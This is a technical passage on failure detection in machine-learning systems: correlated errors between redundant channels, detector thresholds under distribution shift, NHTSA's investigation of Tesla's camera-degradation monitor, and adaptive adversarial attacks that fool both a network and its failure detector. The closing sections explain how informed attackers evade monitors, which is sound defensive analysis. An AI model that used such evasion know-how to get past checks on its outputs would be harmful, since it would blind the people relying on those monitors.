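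Bishop reports that critics objected to the use of students instead of professional developers. The missile task may also be close to a worst case, because it contains many OR conditions. An OR condition hides an internal error unless all its other inputs are false, which happens for the same program inputs in every version. But other experiments also found dependent failures. In a NASA experiment, three programs voting together failed on average a quarter as often as a single program. That reduction is useful but far smaller than independence would predict.

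In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents. Five agent systems running various models produced 48 programs in three programming languages that passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs had computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

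Programs written in different programming languages still shared failures. In 146 cross-language pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three programs removed errors made by only one of them, but not errors shared by two. It cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

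### How much vision networks' errors overlap

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how much errors overlapped between small networks that classified handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs. Training two networks on separate images reduced the correlation between their errors but also made each network less accurate. Adding a layer to one network or changing how the starting weights were chosen made almost no difference. In a further test, five networks each received three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and their errors overlapped much less.

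Camera and LiDAR networks can be compared in the same way. In Cao and colleagues' nuScenes results, the two networks missed the same 37.1% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 29.4%, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.31.

| What differs between the channels | Error correlation | Detected fraction if errors are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights or one extra layer | 0.71–0.74 | 26–29% |
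| Training images | 0.57–0.66 | 34–43% |
| Viewing angle | About 0.25 | About 75% |
| Sensor type (camera and LiDAR) | About 0.31 | About 69% |

The last column is $1 - r$, on the assumption that the correlation would stay the same in more accurate networks. The actual camera and LiDAR networks did much worse than 69%, because the LiDAR network missed half the pedestrians.

The networks' errors overlapped most where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined entropy. For networks trained on separate images, the error correlation was about 0.25 in the most uncertain group but at least 0.94 in the two most certain groups. Those two groups probably contain few errors, so the figures are rough, but they suggest a second network of this kind would rarely catch the confident errors that a confidence threshold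 also misses.

Developers can train networks to make different errors by penalizing shared ones. On the letters, a mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

Larger differences in architecture can help more than one extra layer. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested combinations of detectors and cameras in a driving simulator, counting both missed and false objects as errors. A single YOLOv8n detector had an error rate of 19.4%. When the same detector also processed images from a second camera 30 centimetres to the side, both channels were wrong on 15.5% of objects. When the second channel instead used RT-DETR, a detector with a different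 design, on the original camera's images, both channels were wrong on 9.6%.

A perfect comparison would therefore reveal roughly 20% of YOLOv8n's errors with the second camera, 25% with a newer YOLO model, and 50% with RT-DETR. These are estimates, because the set of objects counted changes with each combination. A different design didn't always help. Comparison with SSD, an older detector, would reveal only about 21%, perhaps because SSD was the least accurate of the first five detectors tested.

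Channels can also use different methods for the same task. Mobileye, a developer of automated driving systems, detects vehicles both by their appearance in a single image and by triangulation from several cameras. Triangulation depends less on what a vehicle looks like, so the two methods should be less likely to both miss an unusual vehicle. Mobileye's description doesn't include a figure for how often both methods miss the same vehicle.

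### Shared errors in language models

When two redundant channels are both wrong, comparing them reveals the error only if their answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wrong answers match on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. A comparison would flag only the other 40%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the two most accurate models don't necessarily make the best pair.

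Adding more models can't compensate for a high correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* examined rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. With correlation $r$, averaging $n$ answers is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For 30 answers, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a value of only 1.65.

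Giving the models different output languages reduces the overlap somewhat. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of cases if they were written in the same formal language and 21.9% if they were written in different ones. On a second set of tasks, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

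### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more supposedly separate channels fail. To find such causes, engineers list what the channels share and ask whether a fault in any shared item could affect more than one channel. The National Academies list sources of error for neural networks that process camera images, and several of these, such as fog, gaps in the training data and wrong labels, could affect two networks at once.

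| Shared item | Possible joint failure | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply or computer | Both channels stop | Separate hardware |
| Training images and labels | Both miss the same kind of pedestrian | Separate data and labelling teams |
| Camera | Glare hides the pedestrian from both | A different sensor type |
| Surroundings | A parked van hides the pedestrian from both | Sensors in other positions, lower speed |

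The usual way to put a number on common causes is the beta factor, $\beta$, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause and therefore affect both channels. The remaining failures are independent, so for small $p$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $\beta = 5\%$, both channels fail together 0.059% of the time, and the second catches 94% of the first one's failures. With $\beta = 30\%$, they fail together 0.30% of the time, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.3. For rare failures, the beta factor and the correlation are nearly interchangeable.

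Hardware engineers often estimate beta with a checklist from IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard. The checklist gives sensors values from 1% to 10%, depending on precautions such as separate cabling. These values don't suit two networks that process the same camera image. The correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for such networks correspond to a beta of more than 50%, and separate cabling doesn't prevent errors caused by shared training labels.

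### When neither channel is known to be right

When channels disagree, the system has to respond without knowing which one to trust. The Swedish railway could switch its signals to red because a stopped train is usually safe. A car on a motorway has no such safe default, so its designers need another response.

With object detectors, designers can choose how many channels must detect an object before the car treats it as real. Nagao and Machida compared three rules using mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that accounts for missed and false detections. YOLOv8n alone scored 0.522. Three different detectors together scored 0.584 when one detection was enough, 0.560 when a majority had to agree and 0.481 when all three had to agree. Adding cameras to a single detector lowered the score under every rule.

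The unanimous rule is dangerous for pedestrians, because if one channel misses a pedestrian, the system discards the other channels' correct detections. Accepting any single detection avoids this but also lets through every channel's false detections. The car can reduce the harm from false detections by responding gradually. If its vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest slowing down and moving closer, which may allow the system to recognise it.

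Voting can also conceal a failing channel. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes voting as failure masking, because the system continues with the majority's output. The software should therefore record each outvoted output. If one channel is constantly outvoted, the system effectively has only two working channels.

### Should developers multiply the failure rates?

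Some developers of automated driving multiply the failure rates of their channels. Mobileye builds one channel from cameras and another from radar and LiDAR, and each has to detect everything relevant on the road. The company argues that the chance that both channels miss a critical object is the product of each channel's chance of missing it. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

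The physical argument for independence is reasonable, since low sun can blind a camera but doesn't affect radar in the same way. Multiplying the channels' failure rates would also greatly reduce the testing needed. A team testing the whole system would need about 3 million cases without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that both channels fail together less than once in a million cases. If the channels are independent, the team only needs to show that each fails less than once in 1,000 cases, which takes roughly 3,000 to 4,000 failure-free cases per channel. Mobileye expects to need tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of millions.

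Even a small correlation removes most of this benefit. With $r = 0.01$, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 cases fail together 11 times in a million. The problem gets worse as the channels improve. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) starts from a human crash probability of about 2 in 100,000 and considers two sensing systems that are each as good as a human. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 4 in 10 billion. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 6 in a million, which is about 15,000 times as high and only three times better than one system.

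*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Mobileye researchers, makes a more careful argument that allows for some dependence. It assumes that any two of three systems fail together at most $c\,p^2$ of the time. A majority vote fails only if at least one of the three possible pairs fails together, so it fails at most $3cp^2$ of the time. This bound is correct, but $c$ may be large. With a correlation of $r = 0.3$, $c$ is about 31 for $p = 1\%$ and about 3,000 for $p = 0.01\%$.

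The team therefore has to show that the dependence is low, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system. The correlation has to be no larger than the channel's failure rate, here 0.001. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases $N$, so

$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.645}{0.001}\right)^2 \approx 2.7 \text{ million}$$

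This nearly equals the 3 million cases the team hoped to avoid. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for conventional software, experiments can't justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates.

A team can still take credit for a second sensor without assuming independence. For each cause of camera misses, it can use labelled drives to count how many of the missed objects the radar or LiDAR channel detected in time. The causes need separate counts because a radar that detects most pedestrians in low sun may detect none who are hidden behind a parked van.

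## How detectors perform when conditions change

Glare can affect a failure detector's performance as well as the network's. Engineers usually set the detector's threshold on development data, most of which come from ordinary conditions. The detector is often most needed for worksheet rows about glare, fog or a new camera. The network makes more errors in these conditions, and the same threshold may flag a different share of those errors.

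### Why a threshold stops meaning the same thing

Suppose the suspicion scores of correct outputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of wrong outputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.28 then flags 10% of the correct outputs and 76% of the wrong ones. Now suppose fog raises every score by 1 because the network's confidence falls on every image, and glare lowers every score by 1 because a washed-out image looks like an empty road.

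| Condition | False-alarm rate | Detected fraction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 10% | 76% | 0.92 |
| Fog (scores 1 higher) | 39% | 96% | 0.92 |
| Glare (scores 1 lower) | 1% | 39% | 0.92 |

The AUROC stays the same because wrong outputs rank above correct ones as often as before. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that glare does not affect the detector's AUROC, although the detected fraction has almost halved. The low false-alarm rate would make the detector seem to work better than usual.

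The mix of failures changes too. As in the earlier coverage example, a detector that handles glare badly catches a smaller share of the errors when glare causes more of them. Silent failures also increase when the network makes more errors. If errors rise from 10 to 100 per 1,000 outputs and the detector still catches 76% of them, silent failures rise from 2.4 to 24 per 1,000 outputs.

### Thresholds fixed on normal images

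Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, tested how thresholds set on normal images perform on corrupted ones. They used networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, European traffic signs and ImageNet. For each network, they set thresholds to give a chosen false-alarm rate on normal images, such as 1% or 10%. They ignored the fraction of errors detected when setting the thresholds, because the errors known during development may not resemble those in use.

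The published figures are the network's accuracy, the share of inputs it answered, and its accuracy on those inputs. The rates below are calculated from these figures for the softmax baseline at the 10% setting, and are approximate because the figures have only two decimal places.

| Images | Error rate | False-alarm rate | Detected fraction | Silent failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal | 4% | 9% | 78% | 9 |
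| Digits, corrupted | 26% | 38% | 93% | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 18% | 12% | 56% | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 18% | 12% | 50% | 89 |
| Traffic signs, normal | 19% | 10% | 88% | 22 |
| Traffic signs, corrupted | 21% | 14% | 90% | 21 |
| ImageNet, normal | 26% | 10% | 51% | 126 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 50% | 19% | 73% | 135 |

The thresholds transferred fairly well for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, where the corruption hardly affected accuracy. On the digits and ImageNet, the corruption made the network less confident, as fog did in the invented example, so the detector caught a larger share of the errors but also rejected far more correct answers. The digit network answered only 48% of the corrupted images, compared with 88% of the normal ones.

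Silent failures can increase even when a detector catches a larger fraction of errors. At the 1% setting, the detector caught about a quarter of the errors on normal digits and about half on corrupted ones. But the network made so many more errors on corrupted digits that silent failures rose from about 30 to about 130 per 1,000 inputs.

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles didn't solve the problem. Across all 11 combinations of method and score, the networks answered between 42% and 65% of the corrupted digits at the 10% setting.

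These results are partly encouraging because confidence usually fell when accuracy did. However, confidence may track accuracy better under artificial blur and noise than under other changes. In the 2026 *ContextShift* experiments described earlier, unusual backgrounds left many objects without a candidate box, while the average confidence of the remaining boxes hardly changed.

### Which scores hold up

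*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) is the best-known comparison of uncertainty estimates under growing shift. It tested networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities, and also on text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on normal images, but the temperature chosen on those images was wrong for heavily corrupted ones. Deep ensembles performed best overall, and about five members gave most of the benefit.

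Good calibration on the test set therefore didn't predict good calibration under shift. This matters most to teams that use Chow's rule to calculate a threshold from costs, because the rule depends on correct probabilities. The problem persists in newer tests. In the 2026 study mentioned earlier, for example, the object detector DETR was worse calibrated at night than in clear weather.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* measured how well scores find wrong outputs. Its benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six image datasets and several kinds of change, including corruption, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. One dataset contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and another contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations. No published method beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of changes. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar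 inputs helped only with a narrow set of them.

The exact ranking is less certain because the study used the AURC, a metric that Traub and colleagues later criticised. Whatever the ranking, the main lesson for a worksheet is that good performance on one kind of shift doesn't justify giving a method credit for the others.

### When the scanner settings change

Medical scanners offer a more realistic test than artificial blur, because hospitals replace machines and change their settings. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer, taken between 2005 and 2017, to train networks that predict how a patient's risk develops over time. The researchers divided the scans by one setting at a time, such as exposure time or slice thickness, and trained on the larger group. They then tested each network on 100 patients from that group and 100 from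 the other. Four settings and four outcomes gave 16 comparisons.

They measured the predictions with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the network ranks correctly by risk. Random guessing gives a C-index of 0.5. The table shows four of the comparisons, along with the AUROC for how well HazardDev, the study's own detector, tells the changed scans from the familiar ones.

| Predicted outcome | Changed setting | C-index, familiar scans | C-index, changed scans | HazardDev AUROC |
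|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant recurrence | Exposure time | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Regional recurrence | Slice thickness | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Overall survival | Exposure time | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Overall survival | Slice thickness | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The second row is worrying because the predictions became much worse and the detector barely detected the change. In the third row, the change was easier to detect but did little harm to the predictions. Across all 16 comparisons, the rank correlation between performance loss and HazardDev's AUROC was only 0.05.

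Some common detectors did worse than guessing. The energy score had an average AUROC of 0.41 to 0.45, depending on the outcome, so it tended to rate familiar scans as more suspicious than changed ones. A survival network produces a raw score for each time interval, not for each class as a classifier does. Most patients survive the early intervals, and training makes the scores for familiar scans strongly negative. On changed scans the scores rise towards zero, and in the energy formula higher raw scores indicate familiarity. A team that moves a detector from a classifier to another kind of network therefore has to check that a high score still means the same thing.

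HazardDev adds up how far a patient's predicted risk lies above the training average. It did best on average for all four outcomes, but its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.59. If the scores of changed and unchanged scans follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.59 means flagging about 17% of changed scans at a false-alarm rate of 10%. HazardDev also gives a high score to any patient with a high predicted risk, so it could flag a very ill patient whose scan and prediction are both fine.

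The individual figures are rough because, with 100 scans in each group, chance can easily move an AUROC by 0.08. Distant recurrence affected about 12% of all patients, so the large drop in the first row is probably based on about a dozen cases in each test group. The low average AUROCs are better evidence because they come from many comparisons.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance concerns a runtime monitor that may have failed in the conditions it was meant to detect. The software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and, according to NHTSA, developed a degradation detection system at that time to warn the driver when camera visibility is poor.

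NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The case then covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and the alleged defect was that the system's controls failed to react properly to poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes and narrowed the allegation to the monitor's failure to detect degraded cameras and warn the driver appropriately.

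Tesla's records revealed more crashes in which the monitor warned late or not at all. In each crash, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The network and its monitor failed together, as one would expect if both depend on the same blinded cameras.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. The update would probably not have changed the other six.

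On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, 2026). NHTSA was concerned about the updated monitor as well as the original one. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and planned to examine six more recent incidents.

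In July 2026 the agency asked Tesla for much of the evidence that an FMEA team would need. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) has 24 items, one of which asks for the time between these events:

- An obstruction to visibility comes into view, and the system recognises it.
- The system recognises the condition, and it decides whether to stay engaged.
- The system first detects the condition, and it alerts the driver.
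- The system alerts the driver, and it disengages.

These intervals determine whether a flag comes early enough to count towards the monitoring rating. The same item also covers which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

In another item, NHTSA asks for the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor, along with their thresholds. It also asks how many of the training and test examples show fog, glare or dust. Tesla said in 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds for this change, which is sensible because new image processing can shift the scores even if the road looks the same.

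The request also covers Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. A less noticeable alert could worsen the outcome even if the monitor flags as many failures as before.

The agency asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public, so we can't yet tell from it what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the removal of radar. He told Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed at the time and ordinary radar made the combined signal worse. Electrek disputes that suitable radars were unavailable.

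Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight items to 23 September, including the crash details and the changes meant to reduce false braking. The time intervals and the monitor's error counts were still due in August. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or sought a recall, and Tesla's answers are not public.

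They may never be made public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) makes a similar request for data on 22 incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) does so for data on eight.

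### Why nine crashes give no detected fraction

Crash reports contain mostly the failures that the monitor missed or flagged too late, so they can't show what share of failures it caught. Nobody files a crash report when the monitor warns a driver in time to avoid a crash, or when it misses glare but the road happens to be empty.

Suppose that one in every 100 missed episodes of glare, fog or dust ends in a crash. Nine crashes then imply about 900 missed episodes, however many episodes the fleet met in total. The monitor detected 99% of them if the fleet met 90,000, but only 10% if it met 1,000.

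The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has also asked for the distance driven in each mode every month. That would give a crash rate per kilometre, which is useful for judging the whole system but leaves out the episodes that the monitor handled.

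The nine crashes exclude everything the original version handled well, so "three of nine" does not mean that the updated monitor detects a third of all failures. If the original caught 60% of episodes and the update caught those plus a third of the rest, the update would detect 73%. If the original caught none, the update would detect 33%. Both figures assume that the update would have given a timely warning in all three crashes and that the crashes are typical of missed episodes. Nobody has shown either assumption to be true.

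To measure the detected fraction, Tesla would need a random sample of drives in which people or a separate sensor had marked every episode of degraded vision. It could then count how many the monitor flagged early enough. The counts that NHTSA requested would help only if the test data resemble real roads and contain enough glare, fog and dust.

### Recalibrating the detector

If a team knows how the scores shift in a new condition, it can change the threshold to match. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 1.28 to 0.28 in glare restores both the 10% false-alarm rate and the 76% detected fraction. But the car then has to detect that it is in glare, which Tesla's monitor allegedly failed to do.

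The team also needs labelled examples from the new condition, including enough errors to estimate the detected fraction precisely. If a detector catches 76% of 50 errors in glare, that estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Results from Ovadia and colleagues and from Hekler and colleagues show that recalibrating on normal images is not a substitute for these examples.

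Raising the threshold until the number of alarms returns to normal, without using labels, can leave many more errors undetected. In the digit experiment, the detector flagged 12% of normal images and 52% of corrupted ones. If Weiss and Tonella had raised the threshold to flag only 12% of the corrupted digits, the detector could have caught at most 12 of the 26 errors in every 100 images. At least 140 silent failures per 1,000 would have remained, instead of 19. NHTSA raises the same trade-off by asking whether Tesla's changes to reduce unnecessary slowdowns in poor visibility also caused more misses.

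### Monitoring for drift

A rise in the share of inputs flagged is evidence that conditions have changed, and a team can track it without any labels. The detector should flag about 12 of 100 normal digits, give or take a few, so if it flags 52, something has changed. Smaller rises take more data to recognise. For the traffic signs, the share rose only from 25% to 30%, which would take several hundred independent images to distinguish from chance.

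The alarm should also go off when the share of flagged inputs falls. In the invented glare example, the false-alarm rate drops from 10% to 1% while the detector misses most errors, and a team that watches only for too many flags would mistake that drop for an improvement.

Drift monitoring is too slow to protect the pedestrian in the camera example. At 30 frames a second, 100 frames take 3.3 seconds, but the car has to start braking within 1.3 seconds. Drift monitoring works better across a fleet or a hospital, where a change that lasts for days can trigger a review before the next drive or scan. Even then, it only detects changes in the data. In Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, these changes were almost unrelated to whether predictions got worse, so the team still has to label a sample of recent cases and count the errors.

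### Limiting where the system operates

The team can also forbid operation in conditions where nobody has shown that the detector works. The system must then recognise those conditions without relying on the network, just as a car approved only for Germany can check its location. For low sun, the car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, and glare can't disable that calculation. But it would miss reflections from a wet road and would restrict the car unnecessarily on cloudy evenings.

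Fog and dust can appear at any time, so the car has to measure them. Simple brightness and blur rules like Kaakai and Raffi's could help, but their results on weld photographs may not carry over to a car camera. Each false alarm would also switch off a feature that the customer paid for.

Limits also don't work if drivers don't believe in them. NHTSA asks Tesla whether 15 public statements, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", match the system's abilities. A driver who has read that post may not take a visibility warning seriously.

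When a car hands control back to a person, the timing of the warning matters as much as its accuracy. A monitor that responds only after the image degrades leaves the driver a second or two to take over. On a planned route, the car can calculate minutes ahead that the next turn will face a low sun, and alert the driver to take over before reaching it.

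## Inputs designed to deceive the detector

Unlike fog and glare, people can adapt to a detector. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a network give a wrong output. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. Some are visible, such as a sticker that makes a camera network miss a traffic sign, but the failure is still silent.

A failure detector may not help against an attacker, because most of the detectors described so far compute their score from the same image the network receives. The attacker can therefore look for an image that makes the network's output wrong while keeping the suspicion score below the threshold. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the attacker has many values to adjust.

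### Attackers who know about the detector

In the classic test of this problem, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors of altered images. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how developers trained it but not the resulting parameters.

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their developers believed, even against the unaware attacker, and the informed attacker evaded all ten. One detector flagged 98.5% of the unaware attacker's altered handwritten digits. The informed attacker evaded it every time, with images that differed from the originals by only about 10% more than the unaware attacker's did. Keeping a detector's parameters secret didn't prevent evasion, since attacks developed on a similar detector also worked.

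A test with an unaware attacker measures what fraction of images a detector catches when nobody has tried to hide them from it. Once an attacker learns about the detector, the images change and that fraction no longer applies. Showing that the detector protects against deliberate attack therefore requires an adaptive test, in which the attacker takes the detector into account.

Even an adaptive test shows only that one particular attack failed. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) re-examined four published networks whose developers had reported near-perfect detection of manipulated unfamiliar images. Stronger attacks lowered the AUROC of three of them to 0.40 or less on every test set, even though these attacks changed the images less than the developers had allowed for.

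### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors have the same weakness. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three suspicion scores: an energy score, a measure of how close the output is to changing, and a check of whether the output stays stable when the image is flipped or cropped. Against attackers who ignored the detector, this combination had the best average AUROC of the methods compared. Gursoy and Mansard then tested it against an attacker with full access to the detector. The table shows the share of images that the network misclassified and the detector failed to flag, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

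| Network | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 96% |
| RegNet | 45% | 97% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33% | 87% |
| Swin-T | 16% | 99% |

The first column would lead a team to choose Swin-T, which did worst in the second.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) found an even larger difference with images altered so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, although the network still gave them their original label. Confidence and energy scores flagged none of these images. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them when the attacker ignored the detector and none when the attacker took it into account.

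Detectors designed to resist attack can do better, but they still lose much of their performance. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a detector of defective products had an AUROC of 0.977 on unaltered images, 0.762 under a standard attack and 0.671 under an adaptive one. If the scores for defective and normal products follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 94%, 39% and 26% of defects at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On another dataset the adaptive attack was slightly weaker than the standard one, so a team should try several attacks and use the worst result.

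The quality of such tests remains a problem. Adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading conferences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that even resistance to small changes in images remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) introduces a standard benchmark for attacks, because weak attacks make defences look stronger than they are.

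### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting an altered image is closely linked to classifying it correctly despite the alteration, although detection might seem easier.

Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance $\epsilon$, where distance measures how much two images differ. It accepts the original image $x$ and labels it correctly. For every altered version within $\epsilon$, it either raises a flag or gives the correct label. Anyone can then define a classifier that needs no flag and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$:

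1. If the detector accepts an image, use its label.
2. If the detector flags the image, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts, and use that label.

Let $\hat{x}$ be an altered image within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image $x'$ that it finds satisfies

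$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector labels every accepted image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ correctly, so the classifier's answer is correct.

The second step would take far too long with a deep network, so the result doesn't give engineers a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because researchers know of no way to use extra computing time to make classifiers more robust. The amount of training data seems to be the limit, and this classifier needs no more data than the detector. This argument is a judgement about current knowledge and isn't part of the proof.

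Tramèr used the result to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, supposedly handled at least 75% of images correctly under attack. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half the attack distance, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. Most of the developers had not run adaptive tests.

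An FMEA team can apply the same check to a supplier's claim. The check doesn't work for stickers, because the number of neighbouring pixels a sticker covers doesn't behave like a distance in the proof.

### Defences with proofs

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can cause a particular error. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, proved limits on a network's confidence in unfamiliar images. They calculated the lowest and highest values each unit could produce if every pixel changed slightly. If a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper limit on the confidence.

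In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes received a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of them. The proof showed that the network's confidence would stay below 22.7% as long as no pixel changed by more than 1% of its range. If the network assigned equal probability to all ten classes, its confidence would be 10%.

The method worked only with fairly shallow networks. These were about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for the ordinary network that Meinke and colleagues later used. Stronger guarantees also made ordinary detection worse. On CIFAR-100 images, one version had an ordinary AUROC of 0.86 and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.42. Another had a higher guaranteed AUROC, 0.54, but its ordinary AUROC was only 0.70.

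Meinke and colleagues avoided most of the loss in accuracy by adding a small certified network to an ordinary classifier. The combination was 94.99% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.01% for the classifier alone. Its guaranteed AUROC was between 0.38 and 0.58 on four sets of unfamiliar images. The low end of that range is worse than random guessing (0.5), but attacks reduced the AUROC of a standard detector to 0.03 or less on the same sets.

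This still doesn't give an FMEA team a detected fraction. The method gave no useful guarantee at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images, and Meinke and colleagues wrote that no existing method could. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) later made it possible to compute certificates for standard OOD detectors.

The guarantees from Bitterwolf, Meinke and their colleagues also cover only unfamiliar objects altered to look familiar, not a pedestrian disguised so that the network misses them. Proofs for familiar images reduce accuracy more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a certified classifier with only 71% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. A certified detector that Tramèr examined could guarantee a correct label or a flag for just 37% of CIFAR-10 images.

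Computing time is another drawback. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the most common class if its lead is large enough. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) note in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that this typically takes tens of thousands of runs per image. At 10 milliseconds a run, 10,000 runs take 100 seconds, which is far too long for use in a car. Their method cuts computing time almost tenfold on standard benchmarks and up to 494-fold on small devices.

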